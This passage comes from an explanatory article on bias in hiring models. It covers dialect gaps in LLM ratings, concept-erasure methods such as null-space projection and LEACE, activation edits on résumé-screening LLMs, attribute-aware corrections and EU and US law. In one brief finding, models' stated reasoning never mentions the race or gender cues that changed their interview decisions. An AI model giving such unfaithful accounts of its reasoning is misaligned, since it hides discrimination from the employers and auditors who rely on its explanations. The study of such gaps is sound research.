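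In the side-by-side test, naming each tweet's dialect widened the gap further for two of the three models. When the models rated tweets separately, naming the dialect reduced the gap for Llama and DeepSeek. So withholding the label sometimes helps, but the models still treat the dialects differently without it. The effect on hiring could be smaller, because the experiment measured opinions of tweets, and competing applicants rarely submit two translations of the same sentence.

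Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, this training reduced the gap for some traits, such as laziness, but increased it for others, including intelligence. The results were also mixed in the side-by-side test. Instructions to be fair reduced the gap in many cases, but their effect depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

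Another option is to change the text before the screening model receives it. Sharma suggests using a classifier to flag writing that reveals an applicant's group and then rewriting it in standard English. This would extend anonymization from the applicant's name to their prose. Researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves meaning, and an applicant could lose credit for something they had done if it introduces an error. The German experiment also suggests that a language model doing the rewriting can introduce new clues about the applicant's group if it has access to their name.

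## Erasing the attribute inside the model

Builders of a screening model can edit what the model computes from an applicant's prose instead of rewriting the prose.

A neural network converts an application into activations, which are long lists of numbers, and its last layer bases the decision on them. With a spreadsheet, a builder can delete the column for sex. A résumé or a letter has no such column, and clues to the applicant's sex may lie anywhere in the wording. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets to predict either the writer's mood or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that the writer's race was no help with either task. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's internal activations. It identified race correctly 64.5% of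 the time in the mood network and 71.5% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. (The race labels were themselves estimates from dialect and location.)

Concept erasure alters a model's activations so that a specified class of classifier can no longer predict the protected attribute from them. It is attractive because nobody has to list the proxies. In principle, one edit could remove the information about the attribute carried by a name, a women's football club and the choice of *Fachkraft* over *Fachmann*.

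### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict the protected attribute from the first network's activations, and the first network pays a penalty when it succeeds. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for a text $x$, $c$ the part of the network that does the main task, and $a$ the adversary. With $y$ as the correct answer to the task, $z$ as the attribute and $L$ as the prediction error, the first network minimizes

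$$L\big(c(h(x)),\,y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(a(h(x)),\,z\big),$$

while the adversary minimizes $L(a(h(x)), z)$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the attribute matters relative to the task.

Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries soon did no better than chance at predicting the attribute. To test whether the attribute had been removed, the researchers froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same activations.

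| Main task and attribute | Leakage without an adversary | Adversary's accuracy | Fresh classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 64.5% | about 50% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | about 50% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | about 50% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | about 50% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. On tweets that neither network had seen, the fresh classifier's accuracy at predicting race from the mood network rose to 59.7%.

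A likely reason is that the first network only has to defeat the current adversary. It can keep changing how it encodes race without ever removing it, and a classifier trained after the encoding stops changing can learn to predict race from it. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets whose writers' race remained easy to predict contained rarer words, which the network had fewer chances to adjust.

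Stronger adversaries helped a little. Using five at once reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy in the mood network from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. Because an adversary can fail while the attribute still leaks, builders need to train a new classifier to measure leakage.

### Projecting out directions

Another approach treats the attribute as a direction in the space of activations and removes each activation's component along that direction. Researchers first tried this on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he" and set the component of every gender-neutral word along that direction to zero.

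In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male before editing and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female. They sorted the edited word vectors into two clusters by similarity alone, and the clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words. A nonlinear classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 strongly gendered words correctly predicted the original leanings of 88.9% of another 4,000. For a second method, which concentrates gender in one number during training and then drops it, the clusters matched for 85.6% of the words and the classifier was right for 96.5%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

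These were the most strongly gendered words, so the figures overstate leakage across the whole vocabulary. The similarity of "nurse" and "caregiver" also reflects what the words mean. Still, a résumé classifier that learned to give higher scores for some stereotypically male words could do the same for others, even after the edit.

Iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, finds the directions automatically. It works in rounds:

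1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Such a classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.
2. Scale its list of weights, $w$, to length one, and replace every $x$ with $x-(w\cdot x)\,w$. The classifier now gives everybody the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than guessing the larger group.

On word embeddings, 35 rounds of erasure reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. The kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so an auditor who tried only that one would have thought the gender information was gone.

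Ravfogel and colleagues also compared their method with deleting words, using 393,423 of the biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of occupation classifiers. Those classifiers recognized women more reliably in occupations with more women. In one version, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how reliably the classifier recognized them was 0.90. It was 0.71 when De-Arteaga's team deleted names and pronouns. Projection reduced it to 0.43, even though the biographies still contained the names and pronouns. Projection also reduced the typical gap between men and women in the true positive rate from 0.18 to 0.09, but it lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%.

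Projection lowers accuracy more when the attribute and the task are related. In one experiment on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues made 80% of the happy tweets African American English and 80% of the sad ones standard English. Projection reduced the gap between the dialects from 0.45 to 0.15 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. The same kind of network scored 76% on balanced data, so the artificial link between dialect and mood had probably added about 8 of the 17 points that projection removed.

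### LEACE and its guarantee

Null-space projection can take hundreds of rounds, and each round removes a direction that may also carry useful information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to stop every linear classifier from recovering an attribute with two values.

A linear score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so if two groups have the same average activations, any linear score has the same average in both. For any convex measure of error, including the standard ones for training classifiers, replacing each person's score with their group's average can't increase the expected error. That average is the same for both groups, so a constant guess predicts group membership at least as well as any linear score.

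Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, the group averages must be equal. Both conditions hold exactly when the covariance between every activation and the attribute is zero. The edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the activations is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\bar{x}).$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. $W$ rescales and rotates the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and $W^{+}$ reverses this. $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the rescaled covariance with the attribute. The formula centres the activations, isolates the part that varies with the attribute and subtracts it.

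A network with only two activations shows what the guarantee does not cover. Suppose minority applicants have activations $(1, 2)$ or $(1, -2)$ and majority applicants have $(-1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$, with a quarter of all applicants at each point. The first number reveals the group. The second averages 0 in both groups and is uncorrelated with the first, so LEACE sets the first number to 0 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged.

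Minority applicants are now at 2 or −2 and majority applicants at 1 or −1. A linear classifier that minimizes the usual logistic error will give every applicant a 50% chance of belonging to the minority. A nonlinear classifier can square the number, which gives 4 for the minority and 1 for the majority, and classify everyone correctly.

Even a linear rule can label more applicants correctly than guessing would. Labelling anyone above 1.5 as minority and everyone else as majority gets three-quarters of them right. The guarantee concerns the expected error of a predicted score, not the number of correct labels.

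This matters in a deep network because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues therefore suggest applying LEACE at every layer in turn. But *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, warns that the attribute may still affect the decision even when a linear probe detects almost no trace of it. The model may still encode the attribute nonlinearly, or later stages of the computation may already have incorporated its effects.

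### Editing a model that screens résumés

Karvonen and Marks measured the effect on decisions directly in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked language models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

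With short prompts the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

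The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. Those passages might have encouraged the models to favour these groups, since the text mentions wanting "as many different voices as we can get". When the researchers asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it returned once they added the instruction to be selective. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent group, so an employer checking them for discrimination would have found no sign of it.

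Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names. They added a line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. A college's name can also suggest prestige or a region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models responded to race.

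The researchers edited the activations of four models whose internals are public. To find the race direction, they ran each model on invented decision scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. They took the difference between the averages, divided each component by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. If $u$ is this direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the groups' average positions along it, the edit replaces an activation $v$ with

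$$v'=v-\big(u\cdot v-b\big)\,u.$$

The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint. It does the same for gender, at every word and in every layer. Setting the position to zero instead severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and never above 2.5, even with the realistic prompts. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, although the researchers had derived the race direction from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is the best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college. It is also an advantage of erasure over blacking out names, which would have left the college visible.

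The edit had side effects, which varied by model. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, measures damage to the model's other abilities.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, points | Average interview rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

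The interview rates are for realistic prompts; with short prompts, no rate changed by more than 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks say the larger changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that can't explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Its average rate rose by 13.5 points, while closing its 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the level of the higher would have added only 6. The edit must also have made this model more lenient for some other reason.

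The models had favoured Black and female applicants, so removing the gap took away an advantage, as hiding names did in the Australian experiment. Whether that makes outcomes fairer depends on the applicants' qualifications, which the study didn't compare between groups.

The gap sizes may also be out of date, since Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in an OpenAI model from 2026. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which reused some of Karvonen and Marks's résumés, reports that internal signals of expertise differed between groups even where hiring rates did not. A model that passes an audit with one prompt could therefore still show a gap with another.

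An edit that removes race and gender also leaves other attributes in place. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covered 29 models and 177 occupations and found that the models favoured women and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones. Later training, which teaches models to follow instructions and human preferences, had increased these effects. An employer would need a separate edit for disability and examples to derive it from.

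### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Several methods from 2026 also try to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) use a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the activations and the attribute are independent. Their method reduces this dependence in small steps while trying to preserve information about the main task. After each step, they train several nonlinear classifiers to predict the attribute and record the highest accuracy among them, along with accuracy on the main task.

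On tweets and the occupation biographies, classifiers could still predict the protected attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods were applied. Obliviator reduced their accuracy to about chance. The loss of accuracy on the main task varied a lot. When occupation labels guided the erasure on activations from a DeepSeek model, classifiers could recover almost no information about gender, and accuracy for occupation fell only mildly. With older models such as BERT, it fell more. Akbari and colleagues conclude that this loss partly reflects how a particular model mixes the two kinds of information, and so isn't always due to a real-world link between them.

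In their next experiment, they made race and mood increasingly correlated in the data, up to the 80% split that Ravfogel and colleagues had used, and the loss of task accuracy grew. They attribute this to the skewed sample giving a poor estimate of the true relationship, but if the correlation is real, better sampling won't remove it.

Other researchers have tried to limit the damage from erasure. Removing a concept can easily remove information correlated with it, so *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) restricts edits to the region that ordinary activations occupy. *KINDER* (2026) aims for independence from the attribute, including for people who belong to several protected groups at once.

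Even linear erasure can be less complete on data that weren't used to calculate it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models, using celebrity photographs and 85 pairs of attributes. On the photographs used to calculate the edit, a linear probe scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On photographs of other people, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

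An auditor who tests the probe on the original data will therefore see perfect erasure whether or not the erasure works on new applicants. These new photographs came from the same collection as the original ones, and an employer's applicants can change much more from year to year. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that their method, too, assumes the training data represent the people it will later be used on.

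### Can erasure restore lost context?

In the earlier example of lost context, career gaps were more common among minority applicants but predicted their performance less well. Suppose the activations contain only two numbers, one for the applicant's group and one for whether the applicant has a gap. LEACE removes the group number and also adjusts the gap number, because gaps are correlated with group. The table compares the scores from a linear model that the firm retrains on the edited activations with the scores from deleting only the group number.

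| Applicant | Actual performance | Score with group deleted | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, career gap | 65 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Minority, no gap | 70 | 70 | 73.6 |
| Majority, career gap | 50 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| Majority, no gap | 70 | 70 | 69.4 |

Both groups now have the correct average score, 68, but LEACE achieves this partly by overrating minority applicants who have no gap. A gap now lowers a minority applicant's score by 14 points, compared with 12.5 when the firm deleted the group label. The true difference is 5 points. If the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 60, it still interviews only 60% of the minority and 90% of the majority, so the people who lost their interviews don't get them back.

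A nonlinear model could do better here, but only because the erasure is incomplete. The adjusted second number differs for each of the four kinds of applicant, so it still reveals the group. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues observed something similar. A different method, which subtracts average group differences, made the attribute easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

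More thorough erasure can also remove context that deletion leaves in place. When the firm deleted only the group, combining the career gap with the applicant's postcode cut a model's error for minority applicants with gaps by about half. An eraser is designed to remove whatever the postcode reveals about the group.

Erasure can also create a new error when the groups differ in the outcome the model predicts. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays, using a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the sensitive attribute because it reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE forces every linear score to have the same average in both groups. A score that detects collapsed lungs can have equal averages only by lowering the scores of patients with tubes or by separating the sick from the healthy differently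 in each group.

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's overall AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.73. For distinguishing patients who had both a collapsed lung and a tube from those with neither, the AUC fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. Part of the original score came from using the tube as a shortcut. But the AUC for patients without tubes also fell, from 0.89 to 0.81. A neural network's overall AUC fell by only 0.02, because it could still use information that LEACE hides from linear classifiers.

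The same would happen in hiring. If minority applicants were better qualified on average, perhaps because only the most confident applied, equalizing the average scores would lower their scores relative to those of equally qualified majority applicants. If they were less qualified on average, it would raise their scores. Some people would welcome that as a correction for unequal schooling, but correcting for schooling is a different aim from treating equally qualified people alike.

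He and colleagues propose removing the attribute separately among people with the same true outcome. This raised the linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs to 0.87. An attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis could detect the tube about as well as after LEACE (AUC 0.77 in both cases). But an attacker who saw only the activations did better than after LEACE (0.86 instead of 0.80), because the new edit keeps the link between the tube and the diagnosis by design. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement, training each classifier on people from a single occupation. In hiring, this approach would let average scores differ between groups when their qualifications differ, but it needs reliable records of both group and outcome. A linear model would still have to deduct the same amount for a career gap in both groups.

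*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which a nonlinear method removes an attribute completely and keeps all other information. One condition is that the other information is statistically independent of the attribute. Career gaps in the example do not meet this condition because they are four times as common in the minority, so complete erasure would have to remove some of the information about the gaps.

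## Giving a model the attribute in order to correct it

Deleting or erasing an attribute can leave an old penalty in place and remove useful context. The opposite policy is to give the model the attribute. A firm can use the attribute to audit the model's results, train the model, or decide about individual applicants. Each use has different effects and legal risks.

### Averaging the attribute out

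Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, wanted to stop variables such as postcodes and credit scores from standing in for race or sex without losing the other information they carry. Their procedure uses the attribute in training and then averages it out:

1. Train the model on everything, including each past applicant's group.
2. For a new applicant, predict the score twice, once as if they belonged to the minority and once as if they belonged to the majority. Leave the rest of the application unchanged.
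3. Average the two predictions, weighted by each group's share of all applicants.

The firm doesn't need to know the new applicant's group. In the notation of the earlier derivation, the prediction is

$$\pi\,E[Y\mid X,A=1]+(1-\pi)\,E[Y\mid X,A=0].$$

A model trained without the attribute computes the same kind of average, but it replaces $\pi$ with $p(X)$, the chance that someone with that application belongs to the minority.

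In the postcode example, the blind model turned the old 10-point penalty into a deduction of 6.7 points inside the minority's area and 0.5 outside it. A model given group membership assigns the whole penalty to membership and none to the postcode. With a minority of 20%, averaging its predictions over the two groups then deducts 2 points from everybody, so the old penalty no longer affects anyone's rank.

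*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to insurance. The formula would give the result most people would want in both of the cases that Hardt and colleagues contrasted. The insurer's price would ignore a driver's home language, which was only a proxy for the group, while the lender's score would still depend on wealth. In the lender's case, race adds nothing to the prediction once wealth is known, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the averaged and blind predictions are the same in such cases.

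The procedure needs members of both groups with similar applications. In the earlier example of a screening model, only minority applicants listed Arabic, so the data include no majority applicants who could show the value of Arabic without the penalty. The firm could estimate the penalty from minority applicants who didn't list Arabic, but it would have to assume that the penalty was the same for those who did.

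Averaging can also make the loss of context worse. In the career-gap example, the right deduction was 20 points for majority applicants and 5 for minority applicants, but the blind model deducted 12.5 from everyone with a gap. Averaging deducts 17, because four-fifths of all applicants belong to the majority. Tenev (2024) warns in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* that if the minority is very small, the averaged prediction is close to the prediction for the majority.

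Tenev proposes taking the higher of the two predictions instead. Everyone with a career gap then loses only 5 points, which is accurate for minority applicants but overrates majority applicants with gaps by 15. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, offer two ways to correct predictions of defendants' behaviour before trial. One resembles Pope and Sydnor's. The other, "minorities-as-whites", estimates the weight of each factor using only white defendants and applies those weights to everyone.

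The table shows how far the minority's average score falls behind the majority's in the two examples. In both, the groups deserve equal averages.

| What the firm does with the group label | Old 10-point penalty | Career gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 4.3 points | 3.75 points |
| Trains with it and averages it out | 0 | 5.1 points |
| Trains with it and takes the higher prediction | 0 | 1.5 points |
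| Trains on majority applicants only | 0 | 6 points |
| Uses each applicant's group in the score | 10 points | 0 |

No method in the table solves both problems. Using the group directly accounts for career gaps correctly but reproduces the prejudice in full. A firm can't tell from the data alone which group differences are prejudice and which are useful context, because both appear as a difference in past scores between people with the same application.

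### A test on mortgage decisions

Tenev tested these corrections on 2,067,993 American mortgage applications from 2018. Mortgage lenders must ask for applicants' race and ethnicity but may not base decisions on them, so mortgage lending is one of the few markets with the necessary records. Tenev changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to denials until the group's denial rate doubled. Models trained on the altered decisions denied about 7.2% of applicants, the overall rate in the altered data.

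| Decisions | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Others denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| With added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Ethnicity averaged out | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Higher of the two predictions | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Model penalized for linking denials to ethnicity | 10.9% | 6.9% |

Deleting ethnicity removed about a fifth of the added denials, while averaging removed about three-fifths. Averaging might have done better with a different cutoff, since the models had to deny more people than the lenders had.

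The last method came closest to the original denial rates but was worse at identifying which applicants had originally been denied. Its AUC against the original decisions was 0.704, compared with 0.785 for averaging and 0.784 for the model without ethnicity. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no difference between deleting ethnicity and averaging, although their effects on Hispanic applicants were very different.

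Tenev then added a different bias that is harder to correct, by denying applications from the neighbourhoods with the largest Hispanic shares. If lenders penalize the neighbourhood itself, ethnicity adds nothing to the prediction once the model includes the neighbourhood, so averaging over ethnicity alone changes nothing. Taking the higher prediction left two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants in place. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better, but a lender has to suspect that location is a source of bias before it can do this, and the model loses whatever legitimate predictive value location has.

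The mortgage data may also leave out information that lenders had. Among applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 80%, lenders denied 75% of Hispanic applicants and 80% of the others, although Hispanic applicants had the higher denial rate overall. Perhaps the Hispanic applicants with heavy debts had other strengths that lenders could see but that aren't in the data, such as steady jobs.

### Accurate predictions with separate cutoffs

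In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that a preference for fairness shouldn't change how anyone builds the prediction. A college should predict each applicant's performance as accurately as it can, using race if that helps, and then apply its preference when it sets the cutoff. If it wants more Black students, it can lower the cutoff for Black applicants and still choose the most promising of them.

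Researchers compared predictors with and without race on data about American college students. According to Inside Higher Ed, selecting students with the predictor that included race produced a more racially diverse class, with fewer students who went on to get low grades. The same test score can go with different college grades for Black and white students, and a predictor without race can't adjust for this, just as a firm reading anonymized applications couldn't adjust for career gaps.

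This is good evidence that blinding can reduce both accuracy and diversity, with two qualifications. Only people who attended college have college grades, so the comparison can't show how well the predictor would work for applicants every college rejected. The argument also depends on the outcome being a fair measure. College grades may be fair enough, but many screening models learn from recruiters' past decisions, and the most accurate prediction of those decisions includes the recruiters' prejudice. Separate cutoffs for each group could offset that prejudice on average, but they wouldn't correct the ranking within a group if recruiters had treated some of its members worse than others.

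### Using the attribute only in training

Some methods try to equalize outcomes between groups by using the protected attribute only in training. They train a model to select the groups at similar rates, then withhold the attribute when the model evaluates new people. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show what can go wrong with this approach in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*

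Researchers simulated 2,000 job applicants whose employer had always hired on experience alone. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men about 11, so the employer hired far more men. The women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. When the researchers applied a method that used gender only during training to equalize hiring rates, the model favoured applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with less.

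The model had to do something like this, because it could raise women's hiring rate only by rewarding features that women were more likely to have. Pope and Sydnor's procedure also uses the attribute only in training, but in this example it would ignore hair, which never affected hiring, and leave the gap in hiring rates in place. Their procedure aims to remove the influence of proxies, while the other method aims to equalize outcomes, which may require relying on proxies more.

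Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers changed some of the women's admissions to rejections before training. An ordinary model then admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the training-only method raised this to 77.6%. Of the 43 applicants who lost their places because of the correction, five were women whose applications resembled those of typical men.

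Separate cutoffs for men and women did slightly better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3%, and could reach roughly 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with decisions the researchers had deliberately biased, so slightly lower accuracy may not mean worse decisions. Separate cutoffs also did better on unaltered data. In a dataset on incomes, an ordinary model predicted high earnings for women at 31% of the men's rate. The figure was 29% with the training-only method and 53% with separate cutoffs at the same accuracy.

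Lipton and colleagues also prove that a rule without access to group membership can't be more accurate than the best separate cutoffs if both select the same share of each group. Separate cutoffs also keep the ranking within each group, so a short-haired woman never loses her place to a less experienced woman with long hair. Methods that use the attribute only in training give a firm a reason to collect features that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job, because these features make the correction work better.

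### Missing and guessed labels

All of these methods require data on the group of at least some past applicants, and many applicants would rather not say. Wang and colleagues note that fear of discrimination may lead people to withhold their gender when they apply for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex. The people who do answer may therefore differ from those who don't. More basically, someone may not want an employer to classify them by ethnicity at all, even for their own benefit.

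A manager with access to sensitive records could also use them to discriminate far more precisely than postcodes would allow. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) made a related objection to the European Union's recent changes to its AI law. It argued that making sensitive data easier to process is especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination, and that lawmakers should instead have put stronger duties on developers and users of AI.

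One way to limit the risk is to collect fewer labels. Lindholm and colleagues built a neural network that never takes the protected attribute as an input. It produces a price for each possible group and, during training, also learns to predict which group a customer belongs to when the customer hasn't disclosed it. The averaging step then works as before. On synthetic data, the network did about as well as a conventional one when every label was available and much better when most were missing. The group could be harder to predict for real customers who refuse to answer than for simulated ones.

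A firm with no labels can guess them from names or postcodes, but the guesses can mislead it. Suppose recruiters in the postcode example interview 20% of majority applicants and 14% of minority applicants, wherever they live. A firm that counts everyone inside the minority's area as minority would find interview rates of 16% inside and 19.7% outside, a gap of 3.7 points when the true gap is 6. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can also make bias look larger than it is.

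Using the guess to correct the gap is worse than using it to measure the gap. The firm could close the gap it sees by giving about nine more interviews to applicants who live in the area, but three of these would go to majority applicants, and minority applicants who live elsewhere would get none. The firm's figures would then show equal rates, while the true gap would still be about 3.4 points. Generali Lince and colleagues report that corrections of this kind generally fail to achieve fairness. In their illustration, a method that treated the guess as the true attribute left the gap between the groups in place.

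Their own method uses the probability that a person belongs to each group to find the smallest change in predictions that makes the true groups' distributions equal. It succeeded where the guess had failed, but it can't avoid the problem with hair length. To close the true gap through the postcode alone, the firm would have to raise interview rates inside the area by about 8.6 points, to nearly 25%, while the rate outside stayed at 19.7%.

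### The law in Europe

European data protection law generally bars organizations from processing special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so auditing a model for sex discrimination raises fewer difficulties. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, to process special categories when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the records and delete them after correcting the bias.

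The EU widened this exception in July 2026. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (CMS, *Guide on AI Omnibus*, 2026) and took effect three days later (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). The Act now refers to a new Article 4a instead of Article 10(5) (Osborne Clarke, 2026). IAPP says the wider permission affects companies that use AI systems as well as those that develop them, and that processing must still be strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for that limit in January 2026, along with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards (National Law Review).

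The permission covers audits, and probably also training a model with ethnicity to remove ethnicity's influence, since that is a way of correcting bias. It doesn't allow an employer to score applicants by ethnic origin, which discrimination law separately forbids. Insurers are in a similar position with sex, which EU law forbids them to use in setting prices.

Employers might not act on the permission soon. The same law postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act also gives little guidance on how to detect and reduce bias. Before the amendment, Ceccon and colleagues complained that providers had to show sufficient efforts to do so, but the rules left the method completely undefined.

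### The law in the United States

American employers face the greatest legal risk when they use the attribute to make decisions. Separate cutoffs treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has also expressly forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023, so American colleges can no longer use the policy that did best in Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison.

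The law on training is less settled. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. But the court said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Lipton and colleagues suggest that training-only methods resemble this advance design. They also point out that deliberate discrimination through a proxy counts as disparate treatment, so a model that hires more women by rewarding long hair might not be legally safe either.

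Legal scholars disagree about how to defend such methods. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim objects to treating them all as affirmative action, because that assumes a designer who considers race to prevent bias against Black people is discriminating against white people. Yang and Dobbie argue that their corrections respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, since nobody's prediction depends on their race, directly or through a proxy. They found that nearly all the commonly used algorithms they tested on New York City's pretrial data violated this principle by including factors correlated with race. Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* says their corrections could reduce the number of Black defendants wrongly detained before trial. Yang and Dobbie's argument seems strongest for averaging, which gives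 two people with the same application the same score and doesn't aim at any particular share for each group. Courts haven't settled the question, and Tenev, who works for a federal bank regulator, declines to say whether the methods are legal in lending.

Auditing is the safest use of a protected attribute in employment, because measuring outcomes by group doesn't change how anyone is treated. Prince and Schwarcz, in the Iowa Law Review, include mandatory collection and disclosure of group data among their proposals against proxy discrimination. They also suggest requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables, as Pope and Sydnor's does. An audit can still create legal risk for the employer, because its record of unequal outcomes could become evidence in a lawsuit.

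Federal policy has weakened employers' incentive to check their models for unequal outcomes. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when it issued an opinion that the employment guidelines are unconstitutional. An employer that corrects its model now risks a disparate-treatment claim, while the federal government has largely stopped pursuing the unequal outcomes that the correction would prevent.

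Private lawsuits continue, and the most important one for screening models is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used Workday's software. In July 2024 the federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The June 2026 ruling also covers class claims over race and sex.

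Because the surviving claims concern outcomes, Workday can't defeat them just by showing that its models never received an applicant's race or age. Both sides will need to compare how the tools treated different groups, so they will need to know which groups the screened-out applicants belonged to.

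## Removing knowledge from language models

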